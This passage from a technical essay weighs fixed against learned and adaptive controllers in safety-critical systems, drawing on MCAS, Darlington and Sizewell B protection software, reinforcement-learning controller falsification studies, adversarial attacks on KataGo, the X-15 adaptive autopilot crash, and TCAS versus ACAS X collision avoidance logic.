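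Boeing had considered this failure. According to Bellamy (2019), Boeing's hazard assessment classed unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS as "Major", two grades below "catastrophic", so Boeing did not have to analyse the failure further. Boeing reasoned that the crew could trim the stabiliser back or cut off its motor. This reasoning had some support, since the crew of the same Lion Air aircraft had used the cut-off procedure on the flight before the crash. But *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, discusses how several simultaneous alerts and indications affect pilots. The NTSB found that the crews that crashed did not respond as the assessment had assumed, and that the regulator's guidance had given no clear direction on how to allow for multiple alerts.

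The MCAS failure is hard to classify as foreseen or unforeseen. Analysts had listed the failure mode, so strictly it was foreseen, but they recorded the wrong consequence for it, which led to the wrong precautions. Listing failure modes protects people only if the analysts also understand how each one will affect the rest of the system, including the crew.

### Accidents from parts that work as specified

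MCAS did what its designers had specified, given the reading it received. A line of thought going back to the sociologist Charles Perrow holds that many accidents are like this. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions, and so little slack between events, that accidents are a normal result of how they work, however good the parts. Bloomfield and Rushby view MCAS this way, along with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447, although they allow that a broken part may start the chain of events. They think analysts often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly, including the mechanism and its operators but leaving out the wider organisation around them.

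Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, has built a method of hazard analysis on the same idea. Analysts using it examine how control over the whole system, including its people, could fail, instead of going through the parts one by one. Leveson and Turner write that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a condition nobody provided for. If so, a table like the cut-out's could be complete for every part of a large system and still leave out the causes of most of its accidents.

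Interactions between parts are less of a problem for simple, isolated functions. With $n$ parts there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that might interact. A cut-out with a siphon, a switch and a fuel valve has three pairs, and an engineer can think about each. A system of 40 parts has 780, not counting interactions among three or more parts. Isolation also helps, because the firing-rate controller cannot move the cut-out's setting or hold its contacts closed. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked because they were isolated in this way, so they stopped the beam whatever the software had done.

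The claim that fixed mechanisms fail rarely and in known ways is weaker for a device's surroundings than for its internal parts. For example, a person who wants the heat back on may bypass a working cut-out with a jumper wire. A device can also become less isolated over time. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

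### Software in nuclear protection systems

Nuclear regulators had to decide how far to rely on fixed programs when utilities began to replace hard-wired protection with computers. A reactor protection system compares readings such as neutron flux and coolant temperature with thresholds, and shuts the reactor down if the readings pass those thresholds. Each function is fairly simple, but there are many. Welbourne estimates that a pressurised water reactor needs about 80 logic diagrams.

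Darlington, near Toronto, was the first Canadian plant to put reactor shutdown decisions entirely into software. It has two shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. According to Lawford and Wassyng, the two systems use different hardware and programming languages, were developed by different teams, and are separate from the computers that run the plant. The two programs came to about 20,000 lines in total, according to Kelly, an engineer who worked on checking them, in *Parnas Tables*.

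The Canadian regulator raised its doubts in 1987, when the programs were already written and well tested. On the advice of computer scientist David Parnas, it asked for a mathematical check, which *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes. The developers wrote the required behaviour as precise tables. Analysts derived equivalent tables from the code, and a separate team compared the two sets and examined every difference. Kelly counts about 21 pages of tables for one routine with 34 executable lines, and people did nearly all of this work by hand.

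The plant received a provisional licence in 1990, on terms that allowed no changes to the shutdown software and required a redesign. The regulator worried that even a small change would mean repeating the entire check. Wassyng and colleagues consider the methods that grew out of this very successful, but Kelly thinks the original exercise cost more than $30 million without increasing safety, partly because the tables ignored the compiler and the timing.

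The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England was designed with a computer-based primary system for all faults and a secondary system without computers for the more likely ones, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1989). The British regulator would not let the software operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. It wanted independent review, analysis of the code, proof that the installed program matched the source code, and tests on randomly generated plant conditions. Welbourne puts the effort at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code.

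Even after this much work, engineers claimed only modest reliability for the software. The figures for Darlington and France are Welbourne's understanding of what the operators claimed.

| Plant | Main protection | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Darlington | Software, 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Different software, 1 in 10,000 |
| French 1,300 MW reactors | Software, 1 in 10,000 | Different computer system for likelier faults, 1 in 100 |
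| Sizewell B | Software | Non-computer system for likelier faults |

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a group of experts for the British government's nuclear safety advisers, refers to 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the limit then in force for software. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (ONR, 2023), the British regulator's current guide for its inspectors, still treats that as the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a special demonstration of quality, the default limit is about three failures in ten demands.

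That limit explains the second system. Many regulators want all releases of radioactivity together to occur less than about once in a million years, while some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can occur up to ten times a year. Protection that failed on one demand in 10,000 would then fail about once in 1,000 years. To meet the target, it could fail no more than once in 10 million demands. A plant could reach that figure with two systems, one failing once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 1,000, but engineers may multiply these rates only if the systems fail independently. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, say that common-mode failures, not random ones, limited the reliability the plant could claim.

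Canada and France accepted a second computer system as different enough from the first, but British practice has been stricter. Littlewood and colleagues do not believe claims that two programs, however different, fail completely independently. They say a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired, may be needed, because only extreme simplicity makes it plausible that a system is free of some kinds of design error. In its guide, ONR now expects at least one of the systems that perform the most important safety functions to be non-computer, and it has recently assessed a Rolls-Royce design for a small reactor that keeps a hard-wired system.

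This treatment of fixed software is close to the one recommended for learned policies in the argument. Littlewood and colleagues tell engineers to assume that even surprisingly small programs contain design faults. They also say that a successful test is weaker evidence for software than for older equipment, because a program's output can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. They do not conclude that the programs are bad. Computers in safety-critical work had a good operating record by 1998, and Welbourne cites 100 plant-years of success in France, but the record was far too short to prove the reliability that people wanted to claim.

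### Which mechanisms satisfy the premise

The premise that fixed mechanisms fail rarely and in known ways holds for those that are simple and isolated, provided someone tests every dangerous mode. Relief valves, cut-outs and the Therac-20's interlocks are examples. The premise did not hold for MCAS, which followed a short rule but was not isolated, because it acted on a control surface the pilots were also using. The nuclear programs were fairly isolated but not simple. They have apparently failed rarely, but regulators would not accept that anyone knew all the ways they might fail.

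Being fixed contributes less than either property. Earlier evidence about a mechanism stays valid while the mechanism is unchanged, which is why Darlington's first licence allowed no changes, but this is equally true of a learned policy that has been frozen. Being fixed also doesn't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

The case against a learned policy therefore depends a good deal on what the policy would replace. In the hypothetical boiler fleet at $k = 4$, the policy cost 12.5 a year and the fixed controls cost 10, but the 10 is correct only if all ten of their yearly failures are listed. If a share $u$ of those failures are unlisted, the fixed controls cost $10(1 + 3u)$, which reaches 12.5 when $u$ is one in twelve. A well-tested cut-out could plausibly stay below that share, but a long control program with dozens of inputs would probably exceed it.

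## How learned and adaptive controllers fail in ways nobody listed

The premise that learned policies fail in ways nobody listed holds if unforeseen failures are a larger share of the total for learned policies than for whatever they replace. The way engineers train policies gives good reason to expect this, and some famous failures fit the pattern well, but tests that compare the two on identical plants give more mixed results.

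### Where the surprises come from

An inspector can check a pressure cut-out against a single requirement, that the burner must stop at 10 psig. Engineers can't write such a requirement for recognising a stop sign, because nobody knows how to define a stop sign in terms of pixel brightness, so they collect labelled photographs and train a network to reproduce the labels. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, point out that traditional safety assessment relies on design documents or code, and so fits badly with components that learn their behaviour from data. Control tasks are easier to specify. Engineers who train a cruise controller can require it to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but they can't write down the right response to every combination of sensor readings.

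Under distribution shift, a learned controller meets conditions that its training data left out. Suppose a learned policy controls a boiler whose flame must rise by 3 percentage points for each degree that the outdoor temperature falls below 15 °C. The coldest day in the training data was −5 °C, which called for 60%. On colder days the policy might continue along the same line, or it might level off at 60%, since nothing in training penalised that. At −15 °C the boiler would need 90%, so a policy that had levelled off would leave the building cold.

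A policy can also cause distribution shift. Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. A small error may put the robot's hand somewhere no demonstrator put it, and its next movement is then likely to be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) identifies both distribution shift and these compounding errors as problems that undermine robots in use. A robot with a 0.1% chance of slipping into an unfamiliar situation at each step will do so in about 39% of 500-step tasks.

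Software can monitor for some kinds of shift. Arshadizadeh and colleagues use a monitor called SafeML, which compares each new image of a traffic sign with the training images in three colour channels. It marks the network's answer as unreliable if, in any channel, a difference that large would occur by chance in at most 1% of ordinary images. Even with ideal statistics, this could reject up to 3% of ordinary signs. It also detects only that an image is unusual, not that the network has misread it.

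Sometimes the training data fit many different policies equally well. Suppose the boiler has one thermometer on its building's north wall and one on the south wall, and their readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ agreed throughout training. Every policy that estimates the outdoor temperature as

$$w x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

then gets the same score, whatever the weight $w$, and chance details of the training run determine which weight comes out. Later, someone installs a lamp that warms the south thermometer by 10 °C. A policy with $w = 1$ carries on as before, but one with $w = 0.5$ is now five degrees out. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers and medical models several times, changing only the random starting values. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test data but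 differed on harder tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

The policy may rely on an input that fit the training data but has no real connection with the task. If the building's doors opened at six every morning during training, the policy may have learned to raise the flame at six rather than when the pressure falls. It would work well until the opening hours changed.

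Every copy of a policy has the same gaps. Suppose each of 1,000 boilers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about one fails each year, and the chance of ten or more failing in a year is about one in nine million. If they share a trigger, such as a record cold night, the average may still be one failure a year, but all 1,000 could fail on a single night once in 1,000 years. The same applies to a fleet of driverless taxis that all run one program.

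Retraining can add failures as well as remove them. If an old version failed 20 of 1,000 tests and a new one fails 10, those 10 may all be among the old 20, or they may all be tests that the old version passed. The new failure rate is 1% either way. A controller that is retrained every night, like the one for the hotel valves, could fail in different situations each day.

### Trained and traditional controllers on the same plants

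These mechanisms show how surprises can arise, but not how often, or whether traditional controllers do better. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) compared traditional and learned controllers on nine simulated systems: cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel supply, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each system came with a traditional controller. Some were PID loops or close relatives, and others used model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead and keeps revising the plan. The researchers trained replacements with several reinforcement-learning algorithms, including DDPG, TD3 and PPO.

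They gave each controller 100 random input signals and checked whether it stayed within a hard safety limit. They also measured its average and largest errors, how much of the time it held steady, how well it recovered from disturbances, and whether it did the job at all. (A car that never moves keeps a perfectly safe distance.)

The traditional controller did at least as well as the trained ones on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. The exceptions were the condenser and the water tank, where the PID loops briefly overshot and the trained controllers did not. The trained controllers did worse on parking and the wind turbine. Song and colleagues think trained controllers do poorly when a system has several outputs or many requirements to balance, because the reward for some requirements can outweigh the others.

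Random inputs turned out to be a weak test, since every system had at least one controller that never broke the safety limit. The researchers therefore searched for inputs that would break it, a method called falsification. For cruise control, the search can use the smallest margin over the whole drive,

$$\rho = \min_t \bigl(d(t) - d_{\text{safe}}(t)\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the car ahead and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the safe distance. The search program varies how the car ahead accelerates and keeps whatever lowers $\rho$. If $\rho$ falls below zero, it has found a failure. The researchers used four search methods, made 30 attempts with each, and allowed up to 300 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts by the most effective method for each controller in six of the systems.

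| System | Traditional controller | Trained controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 of 30 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | DDPG 0; PPO, A2C and SAC 30 each |
| Fuel supply | 11 | DDPG 0; PPO and A2C 30 each |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | DDPG, PPO and TD3 0 each |
| Steam condenser | 30 | DDPG, PPO and A2C 0 each |
| Parking | 0 | DDPG and TD3 30 each |

In five of the six systems, at least one trained controller withstood the search better than the traditional one. Hand-designed controllers can have hidden triggers too. The reactor's traditional controller looked safe on random inputs, but the search made it fail almost every time.

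A count of zero failures may mean only that the search tool missed them, since Song and colleagues conclude that existing tools work poorly on trained controllers. No search method was best in every case. One found a failure in the PPO fuel controller in all 30 attempts. Two others never did, but they were the only methods that found failures in the traditional fuel controller.

The cruise controllers come close to a case of underspecification. DDPG and TD3 were both safe on every random input, but the search made one of them fail once in 30 attempts and the other 25 times. They differed in training algorithm as well as random starting values, so this is a less clean test than that of D'Amour and colleagues.

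Every failure in the table breached a safety limit that engineers had written down beforehand. They had therefore listed the effects for both kinds of controller, but not the triggers. The search also does not show how often real traffic would produce those triggers.

Combining two controllers can create a new failure. Two of the search methods never made the traditional fuel controller fail. When the researchers switched randomly between a traditional and a trained controller once a second, the same methods made the combination fail in 59 of 60 attempts. Switching according to the state of the plant generally worked much better.

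The comparison also favoured the trained controllers, because the researchers tried many variants and kept the best, but used the traditional controllers as supplied. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examines how much this kind of asymmetry matters, using a small drone with an arm. Earlier studies had reported that reinforcement learning beat a standard geometric controller, but the gap was much smaller when both were developed with equal care. The geometric controller had less error once the drone had settled, and the learned one did better during rapid changes. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (2026) surveys controllers built in Simulink, the modelling software that Song and colleagues used. It reports that the AI-enabled models contained no blocks for enforcing constraints, although practitioners expected such blocks.

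### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go provides much stronger evidence of failures nobody listed. KataGo is a free program that plays far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not see its parameters, and it played by the normal rules.

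The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead on points under the rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

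Another adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. With no search, KataGo lost every game. At 4,096 visits a move, a level well above the best human players, it lost 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate only one move before the capture.

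The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its attack from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, once even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily for three years, since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses or identified ring-shaped groups as a reliable way to beat it.

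Programs from different teams also shared this failure. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. Human players have since used the ring trick against both, and against FineArt and Sai. Using a second team's Go program as a backup would therefore give less protection than expected.

More training made KataGo a better player but also made it vulnerable to one of the attacks. That attack worked against its strongest network and against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier and weaker one.

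Go is therefore a strong example of high average performance with an unlisted failure. It is a weaker guide to how often such failures will happen in a boiler or a car, because the adversary searched for the weakness on purpose, and weather isn't chosen to expose a controller's weaknesses.

### Training the failures away

Engineers can study a learned system's failures and train a new version on the patterns they find, but the new version may still fail on variations of those patterns. KataGo's developers tried this kind of training in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring in progress. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

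Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary searched for an attack and KataGo then trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its assessment from small patches of the board, with a transformer. They trained new adversaries against each version.

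| Version of the program | Visits a move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use a ring. People find the differences between them subtle and each attack about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

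The reply is right that the failures form a pattern. Most of them involve misjudging ring-shaped groups, a description specific enough for a person to design tests. The reply is also right that engineers can train a system to resist a particular attack. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just trained on, provided it used a reasonable amount of search.

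Training away the whole pattern is much harder. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that the copies avoid. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The researchers think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, though finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. By contrast, the hand-written rule about passing completely stopped the attack it targeted, but such a rule is easier to write when the bad action is as simple as a pass.

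Work in other fields has found similar limits. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a network that diagnoses errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A new attacker then found a different weakness. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), programs that had learned poker and other small games by self-play did badly when an adversary removed moves they relied on, and longer training did not restore their performance.

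Studying a learned policy's failures could help a boiler owner even if it uncovers only some of them. In the hypothetical fleet with $k$ at 4, where half the learned policy's failures are unlisted, the policy breaks even with the fixed controls if that share falls to one third. Reaching that share would require listing only one in three of the unlisted failures, without preventing any. The Go results suggest this is achievable, provided the list stays valid when the owner installs a retrained version.

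### An autopilot that adjusted itself

Adaptive controllers raise a separate problem because they change while running. Their most famous failure involved the X-15, a rocket plane that flew at up to six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in very thin air and quickly became effective again on the way down, so the best gain kept changing.

The third aircraft, X-15-3, carried an adaptive system called the MH-96. It converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, compared that with the measured rate, and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. A component called the gain changer set how strongly the tail responded. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, the sign that they were close to instability, and then lowered it until the oscillation was small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008),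 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, model its input as

$$y = |\delta_f| - k_{\text{set}}$$

where $\delta_f$ is the part of the controller's output at frequencies where instability would appear, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when $y$ is positive and rises when it is negative.

According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the adaptive system gave nearly the same response in almost all aerodynamic conditions, and its designers did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. It also coped with changes to the aircraft, including a coating that made one side of the tail an inch thicker than the other. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s in most phases of flight, but preferred it on re-entry, where its higher gain damped the aircraft's wobble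 before the air became thick.

But the gain was often wrong. Slack in the control linkages could hide the oscillation and leave the gain too high, while electrical noise could push it too low. On one flight, noise degraded the system so much that the pilot switched to the manual thrusters.

The tail surfaces caused a more dangerous problem because they controlled both pitch and roll but could turn at no more than 26 degrees a second. If a pitch command used all of that speed, none was left for roll. On two flights, this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll. NASA reports that large, slow signals had masked the oscillation in these incidents, so the gain changer raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

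### The crash of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the X-15-3's controls as it climbed through 85,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right when it peaked at 266,000 feet. It kept turning and entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now diving upside down and its control system began to oscillate. It broke apart at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), Dennehy, Orr and colleagues describe this as the only fatal accident to a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

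Investigators disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the crash. Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 without flight recordings from the crash, representing the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb, and fell into a spin while the gain oscillated. They concluded that the adaptive gain could not handle such a sudden change. The simulation shows one way the crash could have happened, but the 80% figure was an assumption, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, although the real one did.

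Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put more weight on the combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, which also affected the pilot's decisions. Orr's later analysis (2017) attributed the oscillation to fixed structural filters and a saturating actuator, not to the adaptation. Engineers had added the filters to keep the controls from shaking the tail at its natural frequency. Such filters delay the signal, and the actuator adds further delay when it is already moving the control surface at full speed. With enough delay, each correction arrives so late that it adds to the oscillation.

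NASA's report partly supports both accounts. It confirms that the filter's delay caused oscillations during development, and it attributes the loss of control after the spin to saturation. However, it also says that excessive gain had made saturation possible even with small commands on the earlier flights. Orr's explanation seems more direct for the final oscillation, but it does not rule out a contribution from the gain changer.

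Either way, the crash is weak evidence that adaptive controllers fail in unlisted ways. Engineers had seen the saturation problem in the simulator and again on those two flights. They had apparently not foreseen the sequence that led to it, which included a confused pilot and a hypersonic spin. The crash is also weak evidence about relative failure rates. The X-15s made about 200 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive system. If the choice of control system had made no difference, a single fatal crash would have had about a one in three chance of happening to X-15-3.

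### Rohrs's objection

After the X-15, researchers looked for adaptive rules they could prove stable. By around 1980 they had several proofs, which generally assumed that the designer knew the form of the plant's equations and lacked only some of the numbers. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues objected that no real plant satisfies this assumption, because every plant has some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as a slight lag in a valve.

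One of their examples shows why this matters. The designer's model of the plant is $2/(s+1)$, in the standard notation for how a system responds over time. With a feedback gain $k$, the model is stable however large $k$ becomes. The true plant has an extra fast lag, $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, and its behaviour under feedback depends on the roots of

$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0$$

Disturbances die away only if every root has a negative real part, which requires $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k$, or $k$ below about 17. Nothing in an adaptive rule built on the designer's model keeps $k$ below that limit.

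Small disturbances can push the gain past that point. For example, the very simple rule $\dot{k} = y^2$ raises the gain $k$ whenever the measured error $y$ is not zero. Rapid sensor noise with a mean square of 0.01 keeps $y$ from settling at zero, so $k$ climbs by at least 0.01 a second. Starting from zero, $k$ passes 17 in less than half an hour, and a loop that had been running well goes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues found the same kind of slow drift in simulations of the more elaborate rules then in use.

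Theorists answered by changing the rules. One remedy stops the adjustment whenever the error is no larger than the expected noise. Another adds a leak, as in

$$\dot{k} = y^2 - \sigma k$$

With the same noise and $\sigma = 0.002$, the gain settles near 5 and stays safe, but the leak also pulls the gain down when the plant needs it to be high. Another remedy pulls the parameters back only when they reach a chosen bound. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* how lessons about the trade-off between stability and performance turned the whole field towards provably stable designs.

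Their 2008 design for the X-15 uses such a bound and allows for the limits of the tail surfaces. In their simulation, it completed the flight with the 80% loss under which the MH-96 failed. They conclude that all 200 or so flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but they simulated only one mission and one kind of failure, which is far too little to support that claim. They had also designed the controller for that kind of failure, a loss of effectiveness in surfaces with known limits.

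A stability proof gives engineers assumptions they can check by measurement, such as how fast an actuator moves or how long a filter delays a signal. They usually have less to check for a trained network. But the proofs that Rohrs attacked were mathematically correct, and their assumptions left out the lag that broke the controllers for the same reason that people leave failure modes off a list.

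## Aircraft collision avoidance under rules, optimised tables and neural networks

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems from hand-written rules, from a table computed from a model, and from neural networks trained to imitate that table. All three advise a pilot or steer a drone when two aircraft are about to come too close. Analysts count a near mid-air collision when aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. None of the systems changes in service, so differences in their predictability come from how engineers built them.

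### Hand-written rules

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, has been compulsory on large airliners worldwide since 2000, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015). Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, describe its logic. In simplified form, it works as follows:

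1. The program divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. Two airliners 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds left. If the time is below a threshold, the program goes on to the next test. (An extra safety distance covers aircraft that drift together so slowly that the time stays long until they are very close.)
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will be too close in height when they meet.
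3. If so, it works out where a climb and a descent would each lead, allowing the pilot five seconds to react. It prefers the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude, as long as that gives enough separation. Otherwise it takes whichever gives more.
4. It issues the mildest advice in that direction that will be enough, such as "do not climb".
5. It repeats the check every second and may strengthen the advice or reverse it.

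If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

In 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Aerospace America's *Examining the aerospace industry’s next-generation software* recounts that TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. But an air traffic controller had already told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. TCAS should then have reversed the DHL crew's advice to a climb, but its logic kept the original advice in force. TCAS already had rules for reversing advice, but its designers had apparently not provided for one crew obeying while the other did the opposite.

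The revised logic, version 7.1, contained only a few changes. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, say that developing and validating it took nearly six years, and Aerospace America puts the time until regulators approved it at nearly 15 years. The work was slow partly because the rules affect one another, so engineers who can read every line of TCAS still can't always predict what changing one will do. Kochenderfer and colleagues mention a correction to one part of the logic that had unexpected effects elsewhere, and say that nobody now knows the justification for some of the rules.

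### A table calculated from a model

For ACAS X, the intended successor, engineers describe how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the advice. The description takes the form of a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost for each step. If $J(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ onwards, then

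$$J(s) = \min_a \Bigl[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \Bigr]$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where it knows the costs, and works backwards one step at a time. Engineers call this method *dynamic programming*.

In a toy example, two aircraft will pass each other in 30 seconds. Every 10 seconds, one of them either waits or moves 100 ft further from the other's altitude. Random drift then changes the separation by −100, 0 or +100 ft, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If they are at the same altitude, drift in either direction separates them. Each move adds a penalty of 10, and being at the same altitude at closest approach adds 100. The table gives the best action and the expected total penalty from each state.

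| Separation in height | 30 seconds left | 20 seconds left | 10 seconds left | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | Wait, 17.5 | Wait, 22.5 | Move, 35 | 100 |
| 100 ft | Wait, 12.5 | Move, 12.5 | Move, 10 | 0 |
| 200 ft | Wait, 4.4 | Wait, 2.5 | Wait, 0 | 0 |

Each entry comes from a short sum over the column to its right. For 100 ft with 20 seconds left, the sums are

$$\text{wait: } \tfrac14(35) + \tfrac12(10) + \tfrac14(0) = 13.75, \qquad \text{move: } 10 + \tfrac14(10) + \tfrac34(0) = 12.5$$

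so the best action is to move.

One entry looks wrong. With 20 seconds left, the aircraft should wait if it is at exactly the same height as the other aircraft, but move if it is 100 ft above or below. When the heights are equal, drift in either direction helps, so moving lowers the later cost by only 8.75, which is less than the move's own cost of 10. At 100 ft, moving lowers the later cost by 11.25. A designer who dislikes this result would change a cost rather than edit the entry. If a move cost 5 instead of 10, the entry would become "move".

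The real ACAS Xa table for airliners covers the last 40 seconds before closest approach. According to Aerospace America, it has five dimensions: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left and the advice already in force. It holds 4.5 million states after duplicates are removed, and a desktop computer can produce a new version in 10 to 15 minutes. Because sensors are imperfect, in flight the system looks up several possible states, weights them by probability and picks the action with the lowest average penalty.

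Anyone can look up an entry in an optimised table, but there is no accompanying rule that explains the advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected that engineers might be unable to understand the logic directly and would have to base their confidence on the methods used to produce it. Their early table gave no alert when two aircraft were close in height and only a few seconds from a possible collision. In the model, pilots always took five seconds to react, so an alert that late would have incurred a penalty without changing the outcome. A pilot who could react in two seconds might have needed that alert. A plot of the table shows where alerts are missing, but engineers have to examine the model to find out why.

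One big advantage of a table over a long set of rules is that a computer can check every entry. Researchers compared the advice in a version of ACAS X with regions they had proved safe under stated assumptions. They confirmed parts of the table, found situations where following its advice could lead to a near collision, and reported these to the developers.

### Tuning the costs

In 500,000 simulated encounters, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that the first optimised logic alerted pilots in 13.1% of encounters, compared with 51.1% for TCAS, but allowed about two and a half times as many near collisions. It also failed in different encounters from TCAS. In one, it advised a pilot to descend while another aircraft was climbing towards the pilot's aircraft. The other aircraft then levelled off, and the early logic could not change its advice. In the same encounter, TCAS strengthened its advice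 and prevented the near collision.

Holland and colleagues report tuning a later version that could change its advice, in nine rounds over 15 months. The first round produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, the advice reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. Hand-written rules would probably not have failed in this way, because a programmer would have had to specify the repeated reversals. Here they resulted from a penalty that was too low, and engineers found them by simulating recorded encounters and examining hundreds individually.

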